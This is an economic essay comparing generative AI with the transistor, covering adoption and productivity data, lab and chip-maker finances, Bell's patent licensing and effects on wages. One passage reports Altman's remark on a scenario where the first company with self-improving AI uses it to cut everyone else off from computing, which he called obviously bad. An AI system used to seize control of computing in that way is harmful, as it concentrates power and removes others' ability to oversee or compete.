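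According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed Americans who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By workers' own estimates, the share of all work hours that AI saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent over the same period. If workers had turned all the extra time saved into output, that would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. They may well have overestimated the savings, or spent some of the time on something else.

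Executives expect productivity gains of the same order. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year. More than two-thirds used AI themselves, but for an average of an hour and a half a week. The survey came out in February 2026, so it provides little evidence about the more capable agents that firms began using later in the year.

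An effect of this size would be hard to see in the official statistics. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend.

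The St. Louis Fed found that industries that adopted more AI have had faster productivity growth, in both Europe and the US. But productivity in industries such as information and finance might have grown faster even without AI, so this doesn't show that AI was the cause.

### Two views of the pace

AI has gained users much faster than the transistor did. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* describes generative AI as spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, when the transistor was already more than thirty years old.

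The two technologies took about the same time to reach the public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. The first transistor hearing aid also came five years after the transistor's invention. The technologies then spread very differently, because anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT, while each new use of the transistor needed an engineer to design a product and a factory to make it. AI spreads quickly partly because billions of people already own devices full of transistors.

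In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want researchers to work out how to speed up testing. Two of the three made a similar case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that in safety-critical fields widespread use trails invention by decades.

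Some of the adoption data support them. Bick and colleagues found that actual use fell short of what AI's abilities would predict by 46 percentage points among receptionists and information clerks and 44 among medical secretaries. They suggest that part of the reason is rules on compliance and confidential data, fixed routines, and workers' limited technical skills. A better model would not remove most of these obstacles.

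The lag may well be shorter this time, though, because an AI agent may be able to learn a firm's existing software and do some of the reorganizing, which electric motors could not do for factories. New firms can also build their work around AI from the start. If agents become good enough at reorganizing firms, fourteen years is probably too long an estimate.

Altman is more cautious about timing than his analogy might suggest. "The world will not change all at once; it never does," he wrote in *Three Observations*. He also expected some industries to change very little, which is hard to reconcile with a technology that seeps into almost every corner of the economy.

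### A part that the buyer owns, or a service

People who bought a Regency radio owned its four transistors, and Texas Instruments, which had made them, could not alter them or switch them off afterwards. Most AI products, by contrast, send each request to a data center, so the supplier can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price.

A business that builds on another company's AI model risks losing access to it. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Businesses that had built products on either model lost access to it the same day, wherever their customers lived.

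Buyers of chips depend on their suppliers too, and in 2021 a shortage stopped production at car factories around the world, but cars already on the road kept running. A product that relies on a remote AI model can stop working even after a customer has bought it, if the model becomes unavailable.

The difference weakens the economic comparison, because it discourages the investment that a general-purpose technology depends on. A toymaker will hesitate to design a toy around a model that may be withdrawn in two years. AI could still spread widely, as electricity did even though it is also a service, but AI models change much more over time than electric current does.

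Open-weight models are much more like the transistor. A manufacturer can download one, test it, and run the same copy for as long as it has suitable hardware. Small models can even run inside the product. But the manufacturer has to supply the computing power, and the model is usually less capable than the best one available.

### A component or a co-worker

A transistor does nothing until someone designs a circuit around it, whereas the agents in Altman's essay are much more like junior employees. With plenty of supervision, they can handle software tasks that take up to a couple of days.

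AI's economic effect depends on whether it makes human work more valuable or replaces it. Cheap transistors made circuit designers more productive and gave them more to design, whereas a cheap AI software engineer may compete with the engineers a firm already has. However, machines built from transistors also took over the work of telephone operators and of the clerks who did calculations by hand. Each of those machines replaced a particular kind of work, while Altman's agents would be able to do many kinds.

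In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, only 2.0 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment, and 2.3 percent said it had increased it, as Tabarrok reports. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more of their business functions were more likely to report employment cuts. If that pattern holds as firms use AI in more functions, the transistor will become a worse guide to AI's effect on wages and jobs, even if AI spreads as widely as the transistor did.

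Another objection to treating AI as a component concerns governance more than economics. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they liken AI to products, platforms or infrastructure, because some advanced systems are no longer just instruments. They may be right about how to govern such systems, and Altman may still be right about costs and markets.

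### Helping to build the next generation

Altman expects AI, unlike the transistor, to design its own successor eventually. The transistor had a feedback loop too, because computers made of transistors have helped to design better chips for decades. Engineers laid out Intel's first microprocessor largely by hand. By the late 1980s they could describe what a circuit should do and have software work out the arrangement of logic gates, and nobody could design a chip with billions of transistors without such tools. In this loop, people still decided what to build, and each new generation needed a factory.

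AI developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. It is not yet clear how much of the remaining work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, AI can take over. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and are testing it. They found that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits this finding, since a computer can check a proof. But in their test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The rejections date from summer 2026 or earlier, and the group plans to repeat the test with better models.

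Automated research would mostly strengthen Altman's claim about cost, since better algorithms account for much of the fall in AI's price, so it would not by itself make AI less like the transistor economically. But it would make the transistor's history a poor guide to timing. Chips improved at a fairly steady rate for fifty years, which gave firms time to plan products around the next generation. Firms might not have that time with a technology that speeds up its own development.

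## Who receives the gains

People who use AI have so far gained more from it than the laboratories that develop it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, while the companies that design and make AI chips earned enormous profits. The transistor's gains also went mostly to users, partly because of an antitrust case and competition among many manufacturers. It is much less clear that workers will gain as much from AI as users do.

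### Surplus and profit

Suppose a customer would pay up to $50 a month for an AI assistant that costs $5 a month to run, and the maker charges $20. The customer gets $30 of value beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus, and the maker gets $15 of profit. The maker's value capture, meaning its share of the total benefit, is a third. If a rival with an equally good assistant then forces the price down to $6, consumer surplus rises to $44 and profit falls to $1. The total benefit is still $45, but the maker's share falls to about 2 percent.

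American innovators keep, on average, a small share of the gains from their innovations, according to William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. The paper uses data on US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. When productivity rises, costs fall, and firms can either cut their prices or keep the saving as extra profit. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits above a normal return on capital and estimated that firms at first kept about 7 percent of the saving. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

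On those numbers, an innovation that saves $100 a year earns the innovator $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and never more than $35 in total. After 16 years it has saved $1,600, and the innovator has kept $34 of that. Nordhaus calculated the innovator's share using discounted future values and got 2.2 percent.

The estimate averages all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody could have charged for, so it doesn't measure the share that transistor makers kept. It also misses profits that innovators take from older rivals, because these leave total profits unchanged. But even if the true share were five times the estimate, innovators would keep only 11 percent of the gains.

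### Why the transistor's gains spread

Bell offered other companies licenses to make the transistor, though it could have tried to keep the technology to itself. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, charged an advance of $25,000 against royalties, or around $300,000 in today's money. In April 1952 Bell Labs spent more than a week teaching engineers from about 40 companies how to make transistors. Texas Instruments and the small Japanese firm that became Sony both took licenses.

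Besides any generosity, Bell had a good legal reason to share the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department had accused its parent, AT&T, of monopoly and sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, a subsidiary. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, free of royalties. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications, so it could not compete in the general market for chips.

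Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues measured the decree's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit, and counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group. In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the matched ones, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

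The study found no increase in innovation in telecommunications equipment. Bell still bought most of its equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer that could use Bell's patents for free had few customers. Because companies had been able to license the transistor cheaply since 1952, the study is better evidence about Bell's patents in general than about the transistor.

Competition also helped pass the gains from transistors on to customers. Eight engineers left William Shockley's new company in 1957 to start Fairchild, and former Fairchild employees later started Intel and dozens of other firms. The average price of an integrated circuit in the US fell from about $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Better manufacturing made the lower price possible, but a single seller would have had much less reason to pass the savings on.

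### The chip companies people do think about

Altman's remark that we don't think much about transistor companies is true of most of them, but not of Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and an after-tax profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents per dollar of sales.

TSMC, the chip manufacturer Altman had named as an exception, kept 51 percent of its $46.7 billion in third-quarter revenue as net profit, according to a South Korean news site (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

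These profits come largely from AI. Data centers brought in 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The transistors in a toy still cost almost nothing, and chips that many firms can make earn thin margins. But advanced AI chips have very few possible suppliers, who can't meet demand. The transistor's history therefore shows that makers' profits can return decades after they fade if a new use makes one kind of chip scarce.

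### Where Altman expects the profits to be

In his March 2025 interview with Stratechery, Altman predicted that most AI models would "commoditize pretty quickly", meaning that they would become interchangeable and sellers would have to compete on price. He expected lasting value in three places:

- **A giant consumer internet company.** It would sell several services as popular as ChatGPT in one subscription, along with new devices, and users would sign in to other websites with a personal AI that had known them for years.
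- **Cheap inference.** This covers the chips, data centers, energy and financing needed to run models at the lowest cost.
- **The best research.** He exempted models at "the very, very leading edge" from his prediction.

OpenAI was working on all three, so Altman was not forecasting that his own company would fade away. A personal assistant could be especially profitable, because a customer can easily switch to another model but can't easily replace the history built up over years of using the assistant.

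Altman put more weight on low prices in a July 2026 podcast, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account with a translated transcript. He acknowledged that intelligence was becoming a commodity. He thought more durable advantages would come from the scale of a company's computing, its place in customers' daily work, a familiar brand and the ability to keep cutting costs. The interviewer asked how OpenAI would recover the cost of training if rivals used its models' answers to train cheaper models. Altman replied that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough.

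Even a modest margin of 5 percent on $2 trillion a year is $100 billion. Users could receive nearly all of AI's benefits and OpenAI could still be one of the most profitable companies in the world.

Altman also said that OpenAI had taken on too many projects, including consumer apps and media, and now wanted to concentrate on selling AI for others to build on. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that, according to the company's president, businesses provide most of its revenue. The advertisements it began showing in ChatGPT in February were on course to bring in only about $1 billion a year. These facts make the first item on Altman's list look less important than it did in 2025. Businesses are probably harder to keep than consumers because they can test several models and switch between them.

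### What the laboratories earn

The table compares the two chip companies with the two laboratories in the third quarter of 2026 (for Nvidia, the quarter that ended on October 25).

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
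| OpenAI (adjusted) | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

OpenAI's results come from documents it gave investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic published its own results before selling shares to the public. Its adjusted profit margin was 15 percent, excluding stock-based pay and a large charge for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The margin was down from 19 percent in the previous quarter, mainly because Anthropic had to rent expensive computing at short notice.

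Much of the laboratories' revenue goes to their suppliers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the breakdown).

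This looks much more like a competitive market than a monopoly, because market shares have shifted quickly and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices. A year earlier OpenAI had about two and a half times Anthropic's revenue, and now Anthropic has 1.7 times OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make for it, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

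Very few companies can afford to enter the market for frontier AI models. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. In 1952, a firm needed a $25,000 license and a fairly modest factory to make transistors.

Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the market, because a company can sell access to one without paying to train it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model close in ability to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A laboratory that keeps its models private can charge extra only for what they do better than the free ones, so its profit depends on keeping its models better.

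Open-weight models play much the same role as Bell's licenses, but no court requires developers to publish them. A developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, though it can keep the next one private. If the best open-weight developers did that, the downward pressure on prices would ease as their old models fell behind.

### One firm, or many

Altman has also considered futures without this competition. In October 2026 he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The fullest account is in Chinese, in 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*. One proposal was an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, that would enforce safety standards. Another would combine the leading laboratories into one body that supplied models to participating countries. In the third, the first company whose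 AI could improve itself would use its economic power to deprive everyone else of computing, or "melt" their chips.

Altman favored the agency. He called the third proposal obviously bad and said he had included it only for completeness, so it was not a prediction about the market. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that he had already voiced fears in August that control of AI could end up in too few hands.

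The transistor analogy doesn't cover the outcome in which one firm dominates AI. Bell had the patents, but it couldn't stop licensed firms from making transistors, and after 1956 it couldn't refuse to grant licenses. A company that controlled nearly all the computing power could set its own price for AI, however cheap AI became to run. Combining the laboratories would also end competition among them, and users would depend on the terms the governments in charge agreed to.

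### What users get

National statistics count what people pay for AI but not the value they get beyond that, so economists have to estimate that value by asking users. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered American users varying amounts of money to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated that users would need $98 on average. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. The main sellers' US revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index* put the value to US consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

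These figures are probably too high in some ways and too low in others. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some private benefits also cancel out, as when every applicant for a job uses AI to polish a cover letter. But the estimates leave out users in other countries and customers of businesses that have become cheaper or better because of AI.

Even if the true value were a quarter of the 2024 estimate, users would have received more than three times what the companies took in. That fits Nordhaus's average, but for a different reason. In his account, innovators make a profit and then lose it to competition, whereas OpenAI has yet to make one. Its investors are paying for part of what users enjoy, and they will eventually want a return. Prices could then fall more slowly than costs, or free services could carry more advertising.

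### Users and workers

The same person can gain as a user of AI and lose as a worker. Suppose translators charge $100 a document and customers order 1,000 a month. AI lets a translator work five times as fast, and competition brings the price down to $20. Customers save $80 on each document. If they now order 5,000 documents, translators as a group still earn $100,000 a month. If they order only 2,000, translators' income falls to $40,000, and many of them will have to find other work. If AI can translate without them, that income may go to whoever owns the software and computers.

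Cheaper translation lets everyone else buy a little more with their wages, so the country as a whole can still be better off. But a translator who gains $98 a month as a user and loses $1,000 in pay is worse off.

Transistors had mixed effects on wages too. Cheap computing benefited nearly every kind of user, but not every kind of worker. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that computers had replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and had made people more productive at solving problems and dealing with others. This raised demand for college graduates and helped widen the pay gap between them and other workers.

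The clearest sign that AI may be doing something similar is in the employment of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used the payroll records of millions of Americans. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic and the rise in interest rates might also have explained the gap, but it remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm.

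Research from 2026 is less alarming on the whole. In March, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but it fits the Census Bureau's survey, in which about as many firms said AI had increased their employment as said it had reduced it.

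Pay doesn't show a general decline either. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in February that employment in computer systems design had fallen 5 percent since late 2022, while average pay there had risen about 17 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. He suggested that AI replaces the textbook knowledge of beginners and makes experience more valuable. Average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024.

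AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start their careers, but it has not yet lowered wages or employment much overall. Most of the evidence predates the more capable agents of late 2026. It also can't show whether firms will replace workers once they have reorganized around AI.

Altman says he is not at all pessimistic about jobs. In the July podcast, he argued that human skills complement AI's very uneven abilities and that people like dealing with other people. But he told Cheeky Pint in October that his industry had not explained very well why the technology's potential harms were worth it, and that people imagine a future with no job and no control.

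### A compute budget for everyone

In *Three Observations*, Altman suggested that the balance of power between capital and labor might require early intervention. He raised the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but he also thought that driving down the cost of AI might have much the same effect. On a podcast in 2024, he had described a version of the budget called universal basic compute, in which each person would own a share of the computing that runs an advanced model and could use it, sell it or give it away.

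Giving eight billion people a budget worth $20 a month would be expensive at first. It would cost $1.9 trillion a year, about four times Nvidia's revenue at its current annual rate.

Cheaper AI and a compute budget solve different problems. Lower prices help people who want to use AI, but they don't help a translator who has lost her income and has no use for more AI. With a compute budget, she could sell her share of computing and receive some of the income that now goes to the owners of data centers. How much she received would depend on computing staying scarce. If computing became as cheap as Altman hopes, selling her share would give her little to live on, even though that share could run a great deal of AI.

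Governments could instead tax the profits from AI and pay people in money, which would keep its value if computing got cheaper. That would work only if the profits were large and governments were able to tax them. If competition passed nearly all the gains on to users, there would be little profit to tax, and governments would have to raise the money from the people and businesses that had benefited.

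Altman returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*, an essay with OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The essay compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and noted that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. In the mid-1930s, most city homes had electricity but only about one American farm in ten did, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to remote farms. The federal government began lending money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines, and by the early 1950s most farms had power.
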